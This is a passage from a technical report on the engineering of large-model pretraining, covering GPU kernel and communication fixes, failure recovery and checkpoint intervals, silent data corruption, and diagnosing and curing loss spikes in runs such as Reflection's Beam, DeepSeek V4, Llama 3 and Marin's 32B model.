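Another of Reflection's fixes left no trace in the weights. Beam's layers repeatedly rescale their numbers, and the kernel that did this took up so many of each GPU's computing units that the programs sending data to other GPUs had to wait. The engineers replaced it with a different NVIDIA kernel that did the same job, which shortened each training step by 10 per cent. This saves about a day and a half over all of pretraining on 6,144 GPUs.

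Reflection also reduced the delays caused by Python, which occasionally pauses to clear unused data from memory. When one process pauses, thousands of GPUs may have to wait for it. Reflection turned off the automatic clearing and made every process clear its unused data at the same time, every 50 steps. NVIDIA's tuning guide now lists a setting for this. Both fixes are what Collins would call relational tacit knowledge, since anyone can use them once somebody has written them down.

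Some developers design the model architecture around the network from the start. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the model shrinks each token from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 before sending it to the experts. That cuts the traffic per expert to a quarter, and NVIDIA used the saving to include four times as many experts. NVIDIA mainly wanted to make the finished model cheap to run, but tokens are sent to the experts in training too.

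### DeepSeek's adaptations

DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that NVIDIA made for China because of US export rules. To limit traffic between machines, DeepSeek sent each token to experts on at most four of them. It also wrote its own communication software, published as DeepEP, which speeds up communication by reserving part of each GPU for it. In NVIDIA's tests, DeepEP occupied 20 computing units on each GPU, and the main calculations became roughly 20 per cent less efficient.

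For V4, in 2026, DeepSeek dropped the limit on machines and redesigned how it split the model. It also combined the exchange and the experts' calculations in a single kernel that handles the experts in small groups. While the GPU computes one group, it receives the tokens for the next and sends out the results of the previous one. The kernel ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives, but the tests were of running a finished model, so it isn't clear how much the kernel sped up training. DeepSeek checked the method on NVIDIA and Huawei Ascend chips and published the NVIDIA version.

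V4's new attention design also broke the usual form of context parallelism, which splits a long text across GPUs. The model compresses neighbouring tokens into a single entry, but some neighbours are on different GPUs. DeepSeek's engineers had to make each GPU pass its last few tokens to the next one before compression. A competitor that copied the attention design from the published weights would face the same problem when training on long texts, although DeepSeek has described the solution.

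Several teams have separately solved one such problem. The Adam optimizer updates each weight independently, so the software can split a weight table anywhere and give the pieces to different GPUs. Muon, a newer optimizer, needs the gradients for a whole table at once. DeepSeek assigned whole tables to GPUs and balanced the load among them. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting each table's gradients on one GPU and sending the results back, which kept the optimizer below 1 per cent of step time. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), which covers the training of a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend chips, also describes assigning each table to one chip. This cut step time by 9.1 per cent in tests on 1,024 chips. The similarity of the three teams' solutions suggests that a capable group can solve this kind of problem, given some engineers' time.

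### Poolside's in-house stack

Poolside, a developer of coding models, describes in unusual detail a training system built for repeated use. It trained Laguna M.1, which has 225.8 billion weights, on 6,144 NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Poolside's training library, Titan, started as a copy of the public library TorchTitan, and the company has since made more than 2,200 changes to the copy.

Poolside spread the experts over eight GPUs connected by fast links and used 8 of the 132 computing units on each GPU to fetch tokens. The units doing the computation start each block of work as soon as its tokens arrive. Five more units handle the traffic for data parallelism, which travels over a separate network and so doesn't compete with the token traffic for bandwidth.

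Poolside also replaced the public scheduler that assigned jobs to machines. At Poolside's scale, the old scheduler could take tens of minutes to place a job, and the new one takes less than a minute. Researchers and production staff share one code base, and the system records the code, data and settings behind every model. Staff can move a change that works in a small experiment into a full training run by altering a setting.

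The company started its next model, Laguna XS.2, just after pretraining M.1, and released it five weeks after training began. XS.2 is much smaller, with 33.4 billion weights, so some of that speed came from its size. But Poolside also changed the attention design, the learning-rate schedule and the data, and it credits the shared system with making those changes easy.

### Public code and local tuning

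Much of the software behind these models is public. The table shows what developers added to it.

| Task | Public code | What developers did themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the model | Megatron-Core, TorchTitan | Reflection developed Unicron from Megatron; Poolside developed Titan from TorchTitan |
| Attention | FlashAttention-4 | Reflection changed Beam's head dimension |
| Exchange between experts | DeepEP, NVIDIA's HybridEP, DeepSeek's newer kernel | Reflection used HybridEP; Poolside wrote its own kernels |
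| Low-precision arithmetic | NVIDIA's Transformer Engine | For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA chose which layers could run in 4-bit and which needed more |

The best settings are harder to share because they depend on the cluster. NVIDIA tuned DeepSeek-V3 for two generations of its own hardware and arrived at quite different configurations. On 1,024 H100s, the main bottleneck was the exchange of data between experts. The engineers ran it at the same time as other computation, which cut its share of the time from 30–40 per cent to less than 5 per cent. This took extra memory, which they had only because they had switched to 8-bit arithmetic. On 256 GB200s, the exchange stayed inside the racks and they didn't need to overlap it with computation. The main bottleneck there was that the CPUs couldn't issue instructions to the GPUs fast enough, so the engineers recorded whole sequences of instructions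 in advance.

NVIDIA has turned much of this experience into a procedure in which engineers make the model fit in memory, choose a split that suits the network, then repeatedly measure what is slow and fix it. It also provides a tool that tests a layout for thousands of GPUs on a single GPU. Sarkar and colleagues predict the MFU of a design before anyone trains it, with an average error below 15 per cent. These tools narrow the search, but NVIDIA's engineers found their own best settings by trial and can't be sure that better ones don't exist, because there are too many combinations to test.

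Developers who don't use NVIDIA's chips have to build more of their own software. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes training on Aurora, a supercomputer with Intel GPUs. The Intel team wrote its own training library and its own kernels for the experts. Those kernels, along with a new way of dividing the optimizer's work, made training up to 1.71 times as fast. When the team went from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles (sections of a GPU), it got about 90 per cent of the ideal speed-up. However, it trained its largest model on only 100 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of what Beam's pretraining used. The test therefore shows that the software can spread a model over that many tiles, but gives little evidence that it can keep training running for weeks.

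## Keeping thousands of processors running for weeks

Beam's pretraining run failed and restarted 103 times in about three weeks. Runs of this size fail often, so a developer needs spare machines, monitoring software and a practised routine for restarting, none of which comes with a weight file.

### Why one fault stops everything

Large training runs are usually synchronous, meaning that no GPU starts a new step until all have finished the last one. Each GPU also holds part of the model or of the optimizer's state that the others need. When one fails, the rest stall while waiting for its data. A single failure may force a restart of the whole job, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its 405-billion-parameter model.

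Adding machines brings the next failure closer. If *n* machines fail independently, each *r* times a day on average, the mean time between failures in days is:

M = 1 / (n × r)

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) estimated *r* from 11 months of records at Meta. On the larger of two clusters, a machine with eight GPUs had 0.0065 failures per day, or about one every five months. At that rate, a job using 2,048 such machines (16,384 GPUs) would fail every 1.8 hours, and one using 131,072 GPUs every 14 minutes. These are projections from a formula that the researchers could check only on jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs, where it fitted well.

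Failures aren't always independent. Several power failures disabled Reflection's entire fleet at once. A job that keeps crashing can also disrupt other jobs. One 1,024-GPU job at Meta restarted 35 times and pushed other jobs off their machines 548 times.

### From fault to restart

To recover, the operators or their software must detect the fault, find the machine responsible, replace it, reload the last checkpoint and resume training.

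A fault is quick to detect when the machine reports an error. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, the system that the Chinese technology company uses to manage its training runs, which checks GPUs every 10 seconds and network cards every 30. Without these checks, most hardware faults would go unnoticed until a timeout of about ten minutes expired.

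A hang, in which the job stops making progress but reports no error, is harder to deal with. When a network card failed during Beam's training, the job should have crashed, but a bug in version 2.27 of NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, stopped the error from getting through. The job stalled until a watchdog timer killed it. Reflection's engineers used a workaround until NVIDIA fixed the bug in version 2.28.

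To locate the cause of a hang, ByteRobust collects a stack trace (a list of the functions in progress) from every process. Most healthy machines are stuck at the same point, so the ones with different traces are suspects. ByteRobust then removes the whole group of machines that the suspects belong to, such as the eight that make up one pipeline, although usually only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept the removal of healthy machines because thousands of GPUs would otherwise sit idle during the search. In one case, the system removed six machines and training continued. Engineers then needed several days of stress tests to find that two of the six had defective GPUs.

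Crashes can also come from the engineers' own code rather than the hardware. Over one month, ByteDance's large jobs had 62 crashes from illegal memory access, and the engineers' code caused 41 of them. If replacing machines doesn't help, ByteRobust goes back to an earlier version of the code.

Replacement is fastest when a tested machine is already waiting. ByteDance keeps enough spares to cover 99 per cent of expected cases, or four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. Reflection used 16 of the 18 machines in each rack for pretraining and ran less important work on the other two until it needed them as replacements. Because the spares were in the same rack, traffic between the model's experts could stay on the fast links. A repaired machine had to pass a stress test of its processors and network links, lasting 2 to 2.5 hours, before it could rejoin the fleet.

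Reloading a checkpoint can overload the storage system if every process reads it at once, so at Reflection a few processes read it and sent the contents to the rest. Storage problems may not show up until a cluster runs at full load. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that the operators of a much smaller cluster, with 504 GPUs, found a storage bottleneck only at production scale.

### Goodput and effective training time

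Reflection defines goodput as the share of a run's wall-clock time spent on steps that it kept in the final model:

goodput = time spent on retained steps / total time

If a crash wipes out the last ten minutes of work, those ten minutes don't count, and neither does the time spent restarting.

ByteDance uses the effective training time ratio (ETTR), which is productive training time divided by total time. For a single run, ETTR is nearly the same as goodput. Kokolis and colleagues include time spent queuing for machines in ETTR's total, and they use "goodput" for the output of a whole cluster rather than a single run. MFU measures how fast the retained steps ran, which neither ratio does.

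### How often to save

Saving a checkpoint too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a crash. Suppose each save holds up training for *s* seconds, the job saves every *T* seconds, and failures come every *M* seconds on average. Between two failures the job saves *M/T* times. The failure then destroys half an interval of work on average, and restarting takes a further *R* seconds:

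lost time per failure = sM/T + T/2 + R

Setting the derivative with respect to *T* to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2 × s × M)

J. W. Young published this rule in 1974. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) give this short derivation in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*. They also show that maximizing the share of time spent on useful work leads to almost the same answer when saving takes much less time than restarting, and restarting takes much less time than the interval between failures.

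Beam had 103 recoveries in 20.2 days of effective running time, an average of one every 4.7 hours, or about 16,900 seconds. If each save held up training for 10 seconds, the best interval between saves would be √(2 × 10 × 16,900), or about 580 seconds, just under 10 minutes. Saving would then take 1.7 per cent of the time, and repeating lost work another 1.7 per cent. The interval does not need to be exact, because doubling it would raise the total only from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent.

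Reflection saved a full checkpoint every 250 steps. The batch size and MFU imply that a step took 2.4 to 2.8 seconds, so the saves were 10 to 12 minutes apart, close to what the rule gives for an assumed 10-second save. But *s* includes only the time that training is stopped, and Reflection's system copied the data to ordinary memory while the GPUs kept working, then wrote it to disk from a separate process. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the delay as negligible. With a one-second delay, the best interval would be about three minutes. Storage may have prevented Reflection from saving that often, since writing 7.7 TB every 10 to 12 minutes already takes a steady 11 to 13 GB per second.

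ByteDance avoids remote storage by keeping copies of the training state in the memory and local disks of other machines in the job. It chooses those machines so that removing one group of machines never destroys both copies. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, saving after every step slowed training by less than 1 per cent.

### Beam's record

The median time from failure to the first new training step was 9.7 minutes. Detecting the failure, shutting down the job and assigning machines took 5.5 minutes, and starting the training program took the other 4.2.

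The job then ran slowly for a while, which Reflection's engineers call the "MFU climb". It took a median of 34 minutes to reach 90 per cent of normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95 per cent. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it got there. These slow periods lowered Beam's average MFU and lost about 2.2 days of computing. Goodput doesn't include this loss, because the slow steps still count as retained.

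Goodput over the 21.9 days was 77.0 per cent, so the run lost about 5 days. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days. If all 103 recoveries had taken the median time, they would account for another 0.7 days, and redoing half a checkpoint interval of work after each would add 0.4. The remaining 2 days or more were probably lost to a few long outages, such as the power failures, and to redoing more work after each failure if checkpoints were less frequent early on.

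For the last 20 per cent of the steps, the engineers relaunched the job with the fixes they had collected. They had adjusted alert thresholds, changed how often the job saved checkpoints, improved the detection of faulty hardware and dealt with login credentials that expired mid-run and crashed the job. Goodput rose from 73.2 to 92.3 per cent. The run's productive work would have taken 23 days at the lower rate and a little over 18 at the higher one. But the later period lasted only 3.4 days, so part of the improvement could be luck, such as the absence of a long power failure.

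From its earlier runs, Reflection expected frequent interruptions, and it had already worked on faster restarts. For example, its engineers looked up network addresses directly and stored compiled GPU code on local disks so that a restarted job could reuse it. They concluded that the failure rate depended more on the cluster than on their software. If so, some of the necessary knowledge is specific to each cluster, and a team has to learn a new cluster's faults as it goes. But the Beam team learned enough in under three weeks to fix much of the problem, and it lost only days by not knowing the faults at the start.

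### Comparing Beam with other runs

During 54 days of pretraining Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. It attributed 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, mostly in the GPUs and their memory. Software handled nearly all of the recoveries, with only three requiring significant work by staff. Meta put its effective training time above 90 per cent despite the interruptions.

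ByteDance reports an effective training time ratio (ETTR) of up to 97 per cent for a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. Its engineers kept changing the training code throughout, but they saved non-urgent changes for the next failure, when the job had to restart anyway. For urgent changes, its ByteRobust system can swap the code on the same machines, which in tests at several scales was about 11 times as fast as putting the job back in the queue.

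Dividing total GPU-hours by failures accounts for differences in the runs' size and length. The ByteDance figures in the table are based on 30-day months and exclude restarts that engineers chose to make.

| Run | GPUs | Days | Failures | GPU-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 6,144 | 20.2 | 103 | 29,000 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 54 | 419 | 51,000 |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model | 9,600 | about 30 | 94 | 74,000 |
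| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | about 90 | 155 | 134,000 |

The last column isn't a reliable way to rank the teams. Beam ran on GB300s, which were newer than the H100s and similar chips in the other runs, and each rack of 72 depends on shared switches. A GB300 also has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, and counting each GB300 hour as 2.3 H100 hours raises Beam's figure to about 66,000, above Llama 3's. The companies may also count failures differently.

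Similar hardware can also have very different failure rates. Meta's two research clusters shared a design and used the same type of GPU, but one had 6.5 failures per thousand machine-days and the other 2.3. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that heavier work on the first cluster may explain the difference. ByteDance's mixture-of-experts run failed nearly twice as often per GPU-hour as its dense run. Wan and colleagues say mixture-of-experts models need more custom code, which introduces more faults.

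Much of the gap between Beam's 92.3 per cent and ByteDance's 97 per cent may come from how often the jobs stopped. If Beam still failed every 4.7 hours after the fixes, it lost about 22 minutes per failure. ByteDance's dense run stopped 175 times in three months, including deliberate restarts, and losing 3 per cent of that time also comes to about 22 minutes per stop.

### Training through a failure

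Restarting everything after a failure becomes impractical on the largest clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by engineers at Meta and elsewhere, reports that 10-minute stalls after each failure left only 44 per cent of the time for effective training. The failure rate of Meta's older cluster would predict about the same figure. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, and losing 10 of those minutes to a stall would leave 44 per cent. The match may be a coincidence, since the chips were probably different.

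Their solution relies on the many copies of the model that data parallelism keeps. When a GPU fails, only the copy it belongs to goes offline and restarts, while the others keep training. The restarted copy then catches up and rejoins. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised effective training time to 80 per cent, with no meaningful loss of accuracy in the finished model.

Google does something similar with its own chips. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its system drops a failed group of chips within tens of seconds and continues at about 97 per cent of normal speed until the group recovers. Previously, it had to wait 10 minutes or more for replacement machines. A developer training at Beam's scale can manage without such methods, but one training on 100,000 GPUs has to build them or lose more than half its computing time.

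### Silent data corruption

Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The causes include manufacturing defects that factory tests missed and wear as the chip ages. A defect may show up only at certain temperatures or voltages, or with certain inputs. Because the GPUs average their gradients, one bad chip can affect every copy of the model.

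In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) measured the damage on small models. They simulated defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then trained GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million weights from scratch, in 7,664 runs, inserting these errors into the computations of one of 16 GPUs.

Between 57 and 76 per cent of the runs, depending on the number format and model, ended with a normal score for predicting text. Errors did no measurable harm to that score when they affected up to 1 per cent of steps, but they did when they affected 5 per cent or more. The format made a large difference to how the other runs failed. For the smaller model, 8-bit runs were the most likely to fail visibly, with 42 per cent crashing, compared with 27 per cent in the newer 16-bit format (BF16) and 17 per cent in the older one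 (FP16). Only 0.5 per cent of the 8-bit runs finished with a noticeably different model, compared with 11 per cent of the FP16 runs.

Faults can damage a model without visibly changing the loss curve. In some runs the loss looked normal while the weights drifted further and further from those of a fault-free run, and the resulting models did worse on tests of language understanding. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) also found this drift on machines with real defects, where the loss was similar to that of a fault-free run.

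Most training software skips an update if the loss is "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation. Tyagi and colleagues found that this check prevents many crashes but misses wrong but plausible numbers. Their results may not carry over to frontier models, which are thousands of times larger than the ones they tested. One chip also does much less than a sixteenth of the work in a frontier run.

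Published rates of silent corruption in real runs depend on what the developers managed to detect. Meta attributed 6 of Llama 3's 419 interruptions to silent corruption, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a run like Beam's would have about one such interruption. In its first *Gemini* report (2023), Google expected corruption to affect training every week or two. For Gemini 2.5, Google's system repeated about 0.25 per cent of steps because their measurements looked suspicious, and 6 per cent of those repeats confirmed a hardware fault, which is about one corrupted step in 6,700.

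Engineers can detect a faulty chip by repeating a step, because the same calculation on the same data should give exactly the same result. Google's system compares checksums (short codes computed from each chip's intermediate results) to find the chip that differs. Google's engineers also scan idle machines for faults before using them.

If ByteRobust's other methods fail, it searches for the faulty machine by running the job on small groups. With 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, it first splits them into six groups of four consecutive machines and checks which group reproduces the error. It then regroups the machines by the remainder when each one's number is divided by six and repeats the test. If the error appears in the group 12 to 15 and then in the group with remainder 1, machine 13 must be faulty. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is typical.

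Even so, ByteDance took an average of 71 minutes to resolve cases where the loss became "not a number", compared with a minute and a half for ordinary GPU errors. One faulty chip took more than eight hours of testing to find. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70 per cent of such faults at ByteDance. Wan and colleagues expect special methods like theirs to matter most when a chip is new, and less as the standard tools improve.

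Researchers are also trying to catch corruption during the training step. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) look for updates that seem harmful and recompute the latest step when they find one, which limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. The detector in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 63 per cent of inserted faults in one small model and 71 per cent in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It caught just over 40 per cent of faults that changed only ten numbers.

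Slow detection also makes checkpoints less useful. If a chip has been corrupting the model for hours, the latest checkpoints contain the damage, and engineers have to go back to one from before the fault began. Saxena and colleagues therefore advise keeping more than one checkpoint. On Google's earlier runs, finding the bad machine could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat a large number of steps.

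## Finding and curing instabilities during training

A training run can go wrong even when all the hardware is working. The usual sign is a loss spike, a sudden jump in a loss that normally falls slowly. If the loss never comes back down, the run has diverged. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the Institute of Foundation Models' account of training six open models, describes a mild spike and a serious one in the largest model, which has 375 billion weights. In the mild spike, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and training was unaffected. In the serious one, it rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell from about 41 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

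To count spikes consistently, the K2-Horizon engineers compared the loss *y* at each step with the median of recent losses, *m*:

z = (y − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of recent losses from their rolling median, and the factor 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation. A spike starts when *z* exceeds 5 and ends when *z* has stayed below 2 for three steps. By this measure the largest model had 376 spikes, 222 of them in stretches of training that the engineers discarded when they returned to an earlier checkpoint.

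Many spikes do no harm. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model trained on biological sequences and text, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found essentially the same loss on held-out data. Engineers therefore have to decide whether a spike needs treatment.

### Causes and remedies

Some loss spikes come from steps that are too large. Suppose the loss is a valley with curvature λ and the learning rate is η. A plain gradient step multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is more than 2, each step lands higher on the opposite wall, so the loss climbs. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a two-weight example in which the loss rises tenfold within two steps before the weights settle in a flatter part of the valley. Whether spikes in large runs arise this way is still an open question.

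The Adam optimizer can cause loss spikes because it divides each step by the square root of *v*, its running average of squared gradients. After a period of small gradients, *v* is small, so the steps become large. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found that *v* shrank before all seven spikes in a model with about 10 million weights. The setting β₂ controls how many steps *v* averages over, roughly 1/(1 − β₂). Lowering it from the experiment's value of 0.999, or about 1,000 steps, reduced the spikes. Reflection used 0.857 for Beam, or about seven steps.

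Attention can also become unstable. The model computes a score for how much one token should draw on another. It multiplies each number in a list called a query by the matching number in a list called a key, adds up the products and divides by √*d*, where *d* is the length of each list. If the weights that produce the lists keep growing, so do the scores. Nearly all the attention then goes to one token, and a small change in the weights can abruptly move it to another. Query-key normalization (QK-norm) prevents this by first rescaling both lists to a standard magnitude. With Beam's lists of 128 numbers, no score could then exceed √128, or about 11.3, unless the model learned factors that scale the lists up again.

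Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used a method called MuonClip instead. It shrinks the query and key weights of any attention head whose largest score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 100 and a score reaches 200, multiplying both sets of weights by √0.5, or about 0.71, halves the scores. According to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Moonshot reported no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens. The paper also notes that fast attention kernels never store the full table of scores, so finding the largest one means modifying the kernel or calculating the scores again.

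Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers use as their input. The total tends to grow with depth, and a few very large values can dominate the rest. Extra normalization layers limit this growth by rescaling each layer's output to a standard size before the model adds it to the total.

In mixture-of-experts models, the router can also destabilise training. DeepSeek traced V4's spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. *Grouter* (2026) suggests that unstable routing sends experts unfamiliar tokens, whose abnormal gradients disrupt what the experts have learned. Developers usually add penalties to the loss for uneven routing or for large router scores. DeepSeek also chose experts using weights from slightly earlier in training, so that the router and the rest of the model no longer changed at the same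 time. This made training about 20 per cent slower, so the software switched it on only for a while after a spike. In addition, DeepSeek clamped values inside the experts, mostly to between −10 and 10. The company says it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works.

Low-precision arithmetic can turn an otherwise harmless drift into a failure. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit, and only the differences between logits affect the prediction. The Adam optimizer can make all the logits drift together, which wouldn't change the prediction in exact arithmetic. But between 256 and 512, the 16-bit format BF16 can represent only even numbers, so logits of 300.0 and 300.9 both round to 300, even though the second token should be about two and a half times as likely as the first.

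*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that this rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before "time-bomb" spikes, which ruin a run that has looked healthy for most of its length. In models with 28 million weights, training failed first at the lowest precision, later with a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit precision, and not at all with a 32-bit last layer. A remedy that needs less compute is z-loss, which Google introduced with its PaLM model in 2022. It penalizes large logits by adding a small multiple of (log Σ e^z)² to the loss, where the *z*'s are the logits.

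A batch of data can set off a spike, but only if the model is already in a vulnerable state. Engineers have often blamed the data alone. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that Google's engineers had about 20 spikes while training the largest PaLM model in 2022, and each time they went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that had set off the spike. Meta's 2022 logbook for OPT-175B describes restarting with a lower learning rate. When Chen and colleagues skipped the offending batches in small models, the spikes still came, only later. K2-Horizon's models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights trained on the same batches in the same order, yet the smaller one had 509 spikes and the larger one 105.

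This helps explain why restarting from a recent checkpoint often fails. Near step 199,555 of one K2-Horizon run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The engineers' software restarted training from step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within a few steps of it. Going back to step 196,000 solved that problem, but more spikes appeared near step 200,520. The software restarted training from step 200,500 more than forty times, and training got past this stretch only after it was restarted from step 200,000.

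Faults in code can look like any of these problems. *No Second Run* (2026), by SII and Xinxu AI, describes a pilot run in which two layers sent far too many tokens to a few experts. A change in the code for the balancing penalty, combined with the optimizer's settings, caused the imbalance. The data loader also failed to keep samples in their original order when the engineers resumed training with a different number of data-parallel copies, a fault that lowering the learning rate would not have fixed.

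### Beam's stability design

Reflection built most of these remedies into Beam before the main run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also lists several alternatives that Reflection's engineers rejected.

| Problem | Reflection's choice | Rejected alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Growing attention scores | QK-norm with learned scaling factors | QK-norm without them, which capped the scores but worked worse on long texts |
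| Extreme values after attention | A gate for every number in a head's output | One gate per head, or "attention sinks" that absorb unneeded attention |
| Sharpening attention on long texts | Multiplying scores by (1 + position/2048)^0.1 | The published formula behind the idea |
| Unstable routing | Bias updates that shrink to zero | Bias updates of constant size |

A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an output. Beam's gates started at about 0.08, so attention had little influence at first.

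To control the residual stream, Reflection normalized both the input and the output of every sub-layer (each layer has two, one for attention and one for the experts or their equivalent). It also divided the running total of the outputs *h* by the square root of their number:

xₙ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / √n

If the outputs are unrelated and each has a typical size of *c*, their sum has a typical size of *c*√*n*, and dividing by √*n* brings it back to *c*. Beam has 104 sub-layers, so without the division the stream would grow about tenfold. The software doesn't need to keep all the earlier outputs, because it can calculate each total from the one before:

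xₙ = √((n − 1)/n) · xₙ₋₁ + hₙ/√n

The next sub-layer normalizes its input anyway, so the division barely changes what it receives.

For routing, each expert has a bias that the router adds to its score when choosing experts. During training, the software raises the biases of underused experts and lowers those of overused ones. Reflection's engineers thought that constant adjustments did harm late in training, when routing had mostly settled, so they reduced the size of the adjustment, *u*, after the warm-up ended at step T_w:

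u(t) = ½ × 0.001 × [1 + cos(π(t − T_w)/(T − T_w))]

Three quarters of the way from T_w to the last step, T, the adjustment is down to about 0.00015. Reflection says this made routing much more stable. By the end of pretraining, the busiest expert in a layer handled 1.04 times an even share of tokens, averaged over the 49 expert layers. An average can hide a badly balanced layer, as it did in the pilot run in *No Second Run*. Here, though, even if 48 layers were perfectly balanced, the busiest expert in the remaining layer would handle only about three times an even share.

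Beam mostly used 16-bit arithmetic, but Reflection kept the residual stream, the router and the step that combines the experts' outputs in 32-bit. It left the last layer in BF16 for pretraining and saw no instability, which seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' results. Beam may have stayed stable because it caps its logits at 30. With a cap, a drift shared by all the logits changes the predictions, so training corrects it.

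Beam's weights file contains the gates and the normalization layers' scaling factors, but running the model properly also requires the residual formula. The shrinking bias updates, the router penalties and β₂ are used only during training, so someone who stole the weights could not read them from the file.

### How Marin found its fault

In 2025, Marin, an open lab that publishes its experiments as they happen, documented its search for the cause of spikes in a model with 32 billion weights. Its engineers had scaled up a recipe that had worked without QK-norm at 8 billion weights.

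For about 70,000 steps the loss spiked much more often than it had in the smaller model, but recovered quickly. Outsiders who saw the curves disagreed about whether this mattered. The engineers noticed that spikes tended to follow unusually large gradients. A typical gradient had a size of about 0.2, but their software shrank only those above 1.0. At step 56,400 they lowered this limit to 0.2, but the spikes continued.

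They then saw that unusually large weight updates came even earlier than the large gradients. At about step 72,200 they began limiting updates more than two standard deviations above the recent average, and they also tried skipping such updates. This may have made the spikes milder. Later they accidentally turned the limit off for several thousand steps.

Around step 80,000 the loss spiked and didn't return to its old level. The optimizer's state might have gone bad, so the engineers rebuilt it using records from the last good checkpoint. Training was stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. The engineers also tried keeping the weights and replacing the Adam-type optimizer with Muon, which looked promising until the loss began to climb.

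Since neither change to the optimizer had permanently stopped the loss spikes, the team concluded that the problem was in the attention layers. They moved the weights from step 80,000 into a nearly identical architecture with QK-norm. The loss jumped once after the switch, recovered within about 10 billion tokens (roughly 300 steps), and stopped spiking.

This doesn't prove that growing attention scores were the cause, because the engineers restarted the learning-rate warm-up at the same time. They also note that Meta seems to have trained larger Llama 3 models without QK-norm. The evidence from the open model OLMo 2 is also mixed. Its developers moved other normalization layers when they added QK-norm, so Raschka writes in *QK-Norm* that it is hard to tell how much each change helped.

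Near step 190,000, Marin's training loss jumped again and stayed up. This time the loss on separate validation text didn't move, so the engineers suspected the data. Their shuffling formula stepped through the dataset at a fixed interval, which could put related documents close together. They restarted training from step 160,000 with a better shuffle and cleaner mathematics data, and the jump didn't recur.

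### Reproducing instabilities in small models

A fault takes much less compute to study in a small model. Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate in models with 28 million to 1.4 billion weights and produced spikes like those in large runs. *MSign* (2026) proposes an optimizer to prevent such failures and reports collapses in models with 5 million to 3 billion weights, some after about 2,000 steps and others after 50,000.

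Other faults appear in a small model only if the right dimensions are shrunk. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian company Yandex, describes a spike in a trial of an 80-billion-weight model that its engineers had not seen in smaller ones. They reproduced it by removing layers while keeping the full width and the same number of active experts per token. Removing layers could have hidden the spikes described in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), which reports that they never occurred in the project's chemistry models with fewer than 10 layers.

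Model size alone is a poor guide to training stability. Marin's trial models with 22 billion and 70 billion weights trained smoothly, but its full run, with a model between those sizes, did not. K2-Horizon's engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint 43 times with the 7-billion-weight model and 13 times with the 32-billion-weight model.

The length of the training texts can also affect stability. *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied a new kind of attention that compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. With texts of about 64,000 tokens, three of the eight pretraining runs failed. In one of them, the numbers in the memory overflowed at token 52,736, so a test on shorter texts would have missed the problem. Even a run that finished normally had values above 10³⁶ in its memory, and the loss showed little sign of this.

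### Choosing a remedy

Developers have published all these remedies, but readers still have to work out which one fits a given symptom. Marin's engineers wrote in their June 2025 log that they already knew QK-norm was a good idea when they started but didn't think their model needed it. They lacked the judgement to see that smooth trials were weak evidence about a longer run.

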